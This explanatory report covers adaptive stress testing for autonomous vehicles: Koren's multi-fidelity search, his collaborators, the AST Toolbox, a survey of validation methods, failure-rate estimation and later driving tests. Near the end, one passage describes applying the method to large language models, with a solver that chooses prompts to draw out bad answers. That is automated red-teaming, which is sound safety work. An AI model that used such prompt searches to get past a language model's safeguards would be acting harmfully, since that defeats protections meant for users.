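In the time study, a low-fidelity step probably takes about as much computation as a high-fidelity one, since the same simulator is just using a longer time step. The total is then 40,830 steps, 9% fewer than the 44,800 needed to search directly. With a new network, it is 45,360, slightly more than direct search. In the tracker study, leaving out a small smoothing filter would not save much computation per step either, so the method probably took more computation overall. These studies were stand-ins for the bigger differences between real simulators, where low-fidelity steps could save far more computation. The perception study is the most convincing, because the method would need less computation than direct search even if both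 kinds of step took the same amount.

The figures for the reused network also come from cases that favor it. Koren and colleagues reported that in several other cases it never found a crash, while a new network did. They suspected that its behavior had become too fixed in the low-fidelity simulator for it to explore. They advised trying the reused network first and training a new one if it fails, in which case the tester needs computing time for both attempts.

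In every study, the crashes from the backward algorithm had better rewards than those from the direct search, but none of them looks likely. In the time study, the rewards ranged from −746 to −820. Koren and colleagues probably used the AST Toolbox's driving reward, since they ran the simulations in that package. If so, these rewards correspond to an average Mahalanobis distance of about 15 or 16 at each of 50 steps. Ordinary random variation in six independent quantities would give an average distance of about 2.4. The comparison therefore shows how quickly each search found a crash, but gives little evidence of which would get closer to the most likely one.

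The last study used NVIDIA's DriveSim. After 265,450 steps in the low-fidelity simulator, the search found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours (about 9 seconds per step). Koren and colleagues did not run a direct search for comparison. At that pace, the 44,800 steps that the direct search needed in the time study would have taken about four and a half days.

The fast simulator steps add little to the total time here. A sample log in the AST Toolbox's *Tutorial* shows the crosswalk simulator running a batch of 5,000 steps, including training, in about 8 seconds. On similar hardware, the whole search using these fast steps would take around seven minutes. The saving was almost certainly real, unless a direct search would have succeeded unusually quickly by luck.

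The car in DriveSim still ran the modified Intelligent Driver Model, so the demonstration shows that the method can work with an industrial simulator, but not that it can find faults in industrial driving software. All measured comparisons in the three papers use this same simple model at a single crosswalk.

Koren and colleagues acknowledged that some failures in a detailed simulator may have no counterpart in a simpler one, and that starting from crashes found in the simpler one could make these failures harder to find. They considered this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure. It is still an awkward limitation, because a large part of the reason to use a detailed simulator is to find faults that appear only when the full software is running.

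Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, called Koren's work the only earlier study of safety validation with simulators of different fidelity, but objected that information flowed only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. Their algorithm also uses high-fidelity results to correct what it has learned from the low-fidelity simulator, and returns to that simulator when its estimates are uncertain. In a four-by-four grid world, with 25 trials per method, it initially found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the high-fidelity simulator alone. The advantage shrank as samples accumulated, and they did not compare their algorithm with Koren's method.

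In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) presented an algorithm that chooses both the next test and the simulator to run it in by dividing the expected information gain by the simulator's measured relative cost. Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, cited Koren's use of backward training and wrote that it remains difficult to transfer actions from a simplified simulator to a full one in a way that produces realistic safety violations.

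## Who did Koren work with, and how has their shared work been used since?

Koren wrote most of his papers with members of Kochenderfer's laboratory and its close collaborators. Three of them, Ritchie Lee, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, also developed their own validation methods.

Lee, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, led the aircraft studies that Koren extended to cars. In his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) credited Lee with originally developing adaptive stress testing. Lee co-wrote the 2018 crosswalk paper and the later survey with Koren and served on Koren's degree committee. Lee and other colleagues also created a differential version without Koren, which stress tests one system relative to another. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the established collision avoidance system, and became more confident that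 ACAS X would be safer.

Corso was a doctoral student alongside Koren. Kochenderfer supervised both dissertations, and Dorsa Sadigh sat on both committees. Corso co-wrote the formulation paper and the Toolbox paper with Koren and was first author of the survey. Koren did not co-write Corso's paper on blame and variety in crashes.

Koren's dissertation was mostly about finding a likely crash with less effort. Corso's dissertation, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), focused more on describing failures and sampling many of them. He used genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas, to find logical descriptions of the disturbances that cause failures. One such description might be that the pedestrian speeds up at some point in the first two seconds. An engineer can probably learn more from that than from a list of 600 numbers.

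Corso also worked on scenarios with several road users. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the survey, the researchers paired each road user with the car under test, solved each two-party problem separately, and combined the solutions with a neural network. They then refined the result in the full scenario.

The survey appears to be Moss's only paper with Koren, although he thanked Koren, Corso and Alex Koufos in his thesis for their feedback. Moss adapted adaptive stress testing to systems that give no result until a run is over. His example was software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also covers this example. The solver picks the waypoints one at a time, and the software receives the whole route at the end. The reward depends on how severe and how likely the failure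 was. In one type of failure, the length of a turn did not match the calculated length. GE supported part of the work, and Moss intended to report the failures to the developers before they deployed the software.

### The AST Toolbox

The last contribution in Koren's dissertation was the AST Toolbox, a free Python package. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* credits the accompanying paper to Xiaobai Ma, Koren, Corso, Katie Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer. In *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, Koren argued that validation techniques must become widely available as more organizations develop autonomous systems. Moss went further, calling on researchers to treat ideas about validation as collaborative and non-competitive so that everyone's systems become safer.

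The package includes the three kinds of solver from Koren's research: Monte Carlo tree search, deep reinforcement learning and go-explore. According to the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Usage* page, a user has to supply three pieces of code:

- **ASTSimulator** lets the Toolbox control the user's simulator.
- **ASTSpaces** defines the possible states and the disturbances the solver may choose.
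- **ASTReward** calculates the reward.

The Toolbox then turns the simulator into a "gym environment", a standard format that existing reinforcement learning software can use. Users don't have to write a solver, but they still need a realistic simulator, a definition of failure, and a model of how people and sensors normally behave, which is arguably the harder work.

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory released the package in May 2020. The changelog on its *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2020) page lists a "fix for Backward Algorithm" that September. It is unclear what was wrong or whether it affected the results in Koren and Kochenderfer's 2020 paper.

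The Toolbox now looks unmaintained. Ecosyste.ms' *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* page, which tracks the code repository, showed 22 open issues in August 2025 and no changes since December 2022. The developers tell users to install it only through Docker, which bundles a program with the versions of other software it needs, because updates to that software had caused conflicts. They promised a fix but probably never released one. The repository had 35 stars, a rough sign that few people outside the laboratory used it.

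Moss's equivalent in the Julia programming language, POMDPStressTesting.jl, is somewhat newer. Ecosyste.ms dates its last change to February 2024.

### The survey of validation methods

Corso, Moss, Koren, Lee and Kochenderfer posted their survey in 2020, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2021. It covers black-box methods for finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues sorted the methods into four families.

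| Family | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Adjusts a whole sequence of disturbances to lower a safety score | Needs only the score, not the simulator's state | The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length |
| Path planning | Builds a tree of situations the simulation can reach | Reuses parts of earlier runs | Must replay or restore situations exactly |
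| Reinforcement learning | Learns a rule for choosing the next disturbance | Copes with long runs and random events | Can need many runs and delicate training |
| Importance sampling | Samples failures more often, then corrects for having done so | Estimates the probability of failure | Needs many examples of failure |

Adaptive stress testing is a reinforcement learning method. Most such methods need the simulator's state, but Corso and colleagues cited Koren's 2019 work as an exception.

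They did not name a best method, because the choice depends on the task and on what the simulator allows. The blog post predicts that the hardest problems will need hybrid methods. It also lists two open problems: scaling to complex scenarios, and determining how confident a tester can be in a system when the search finds no failure.

Corso and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical formula, to bound the chance that random tests find no failures in a system that fails more often than is acceptable. The bound is 2e^(−2Np₀²), where N is the number of runs and p₀ is the highest acceptable failure probability. With this formula, ruling out a failure probability of one in a thousand with 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million runs without a failure.

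That is far more than necessary, since the calculation used for crash-free road miles gives about 3,000 runs. But neither calculation applies to adaptive stress testing, because its solver selects the disturbances instead of drawing them at their natural frequencies. A search that finds no failures is somewhat reassuring, but it's hard to quantify how much.

### Why the most likely failure does not give a failure rate

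Suppose car A can crash in only one way, with a probability of one in a million. Car B can crash in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. Car B's most likely crash is a tenth as likely as car A's, but its total crash probability is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. A tester who compared only the most likely crashes would wrongly conclude that car B is safer.

In Koren's crosswalk scenario, the score of a single run is based on a probability density rather than a probability, because the disturbances are continuous. The density's value depends on the units. Measuring all 600 numbers in a 100-step run in centimeters instead of meters would divide it by 10^1200. Runs of the same length would still rank in the same order, so the search still works, but its result doesn't give a crash rate.

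The share of runs in which the solver causes a crash is no use as a crash rate either, because the solver is trying to cause one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of run i in normal conditions, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tester's simulations. Suppose pedestrians lunge in front of the car once in 10,000 approaches, and every lunge causes a crash. A tester who makes them lunge half the time will see about 500 crashes in 1,000 runs. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct.

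The correction requires that the tester's sampling be able to produce every kind of failure, and it works well only if none is too rare in the sample. A solver that has converged on one crash will almost never produce the others, so the estimate will usually be too low. Corso's dissertation addressed this with a learned sampling rule that approximates the whole range of failures.

### Later work by the collaborators

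Insurers need failure rates and costs, and Moss worked toward estimating them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), Moss, Gupta and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to collect many crashes and recorded the closing speed in each as a measure of severity. The insurer Allstate sponsored the project and Corso advised it, but Koren was not an author or advisor.

They also noted that the method requires the probability of each disturbance, which many detailed simulators do not provide. They therefore ran the simulator several times and fit a model of the car's perception errors. They summarized risk with measures such as the failure rate and the average severity of the worst crashes. These measures would describe real driving only if the researchers corrected for the search's bias toward failures.

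In 2025, Moss and Sydney Katz founded Valgo with Jon Qian, an actuary. According to Y Combinator's *Valgo* page, the company uses simulations to estimate losses for insurers of autonomous trucks and robots, which have almost no claims history.

Moss and Katz also wrote a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, with Kochenderfer and Corso. Three of the four worked on the survey, but Koren is not an author of the textbook. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, it covers falsification and failure probability estimation. It also covers formal methods, which the survey left out. A free PDF was already available when a speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied the book's algorithms to aircraft collision avoidance. Booktopia's page for the book lists the e-book's release date as 10 November 2026.

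Kochenderfer has since applied the method to large language models. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, lists his project to build an automated framework for evaluating them with adaptive stress testing. In April 2025, his laboratory also started ASTRA-RL, a toolbox that Ecosyste.ms describes as combining adaptive stress testing with adversarial training. Neither project description names Koren. In this work, the language model presumably takes the place of the car, and the solver chooses prompts instead of a pedestrian's movements. The tester would then need a model of which prompts are likely and a way to recognize a bad answer, which is harder to define than a collision.

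### Later driving tests

Other researchers have cited Koren's driving work more often than they have tested it. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) builds directly on adaptive stress testing and adds situations that experts consider critical. Giamattei and colleagues cited Koren's 2018 paper, but their replication study tested MORLOT, a different method from Haq, Shin and Briand's *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022).

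MORLOT tries to make a car violate as many as possible of six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting a pedestrian, rather than looking for likely failures. The car ran TransFuser, a neural network driving system, in the detailed simulator CARLA. Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and two versions of random testing for 20 four-hour sessions each on each of three routes, 720 hours in total.

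One of the two random versions detected violations with the simulator's collision and lane sensors, as MORLOT did. The other used only calculated distances, which often stayed just above zero in a collision, so it missed many crashes. The table shows the average number of violations per session.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
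| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's apparent advantage came from the missed crashes. When both methods used the same sensors, they did not differ significantly in how many requirements they got the car to violate. One reason was that MORLOT stored what it learned under the exact values of 19 variables, so it treated almost every situation as new.

Giamattei and colleagues then tried a neural network that could generalize between similar situations, and gave it the single goal of making the car hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. The reward at each step was higher when the vehicles were closer, and on the left turn the network learned to bring them close without a crash.

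This is a warning about distance heuristics like Koren's, although his 2018 version was less exposed to the problem because it counted distance only once, at the end of a run without a crash. The solver therefore could not build up reward by staying close to the car.

Liang and Zheng cited Koren's 2018 and 2021 papers but also did not compare their method with his. They did test learned search against a car that uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a modified form of which Koren used. On a straight road, random testing caused violations in 0.1% of runs and ordinary reinforcement learning in 5.2%. Where lanes merged, the rates were 5.4% and 11.0%. Learning therefore improved on random testing by a much larger factor on the straight road, where random testing rarely caused violations. Their own method, which trains several vehicles to cooperate, reached 10.1% on the straight road and 11.1% at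 the merge, but they counted a violation only if at least two nearby vehicles contributed to it, which favors cooperation.
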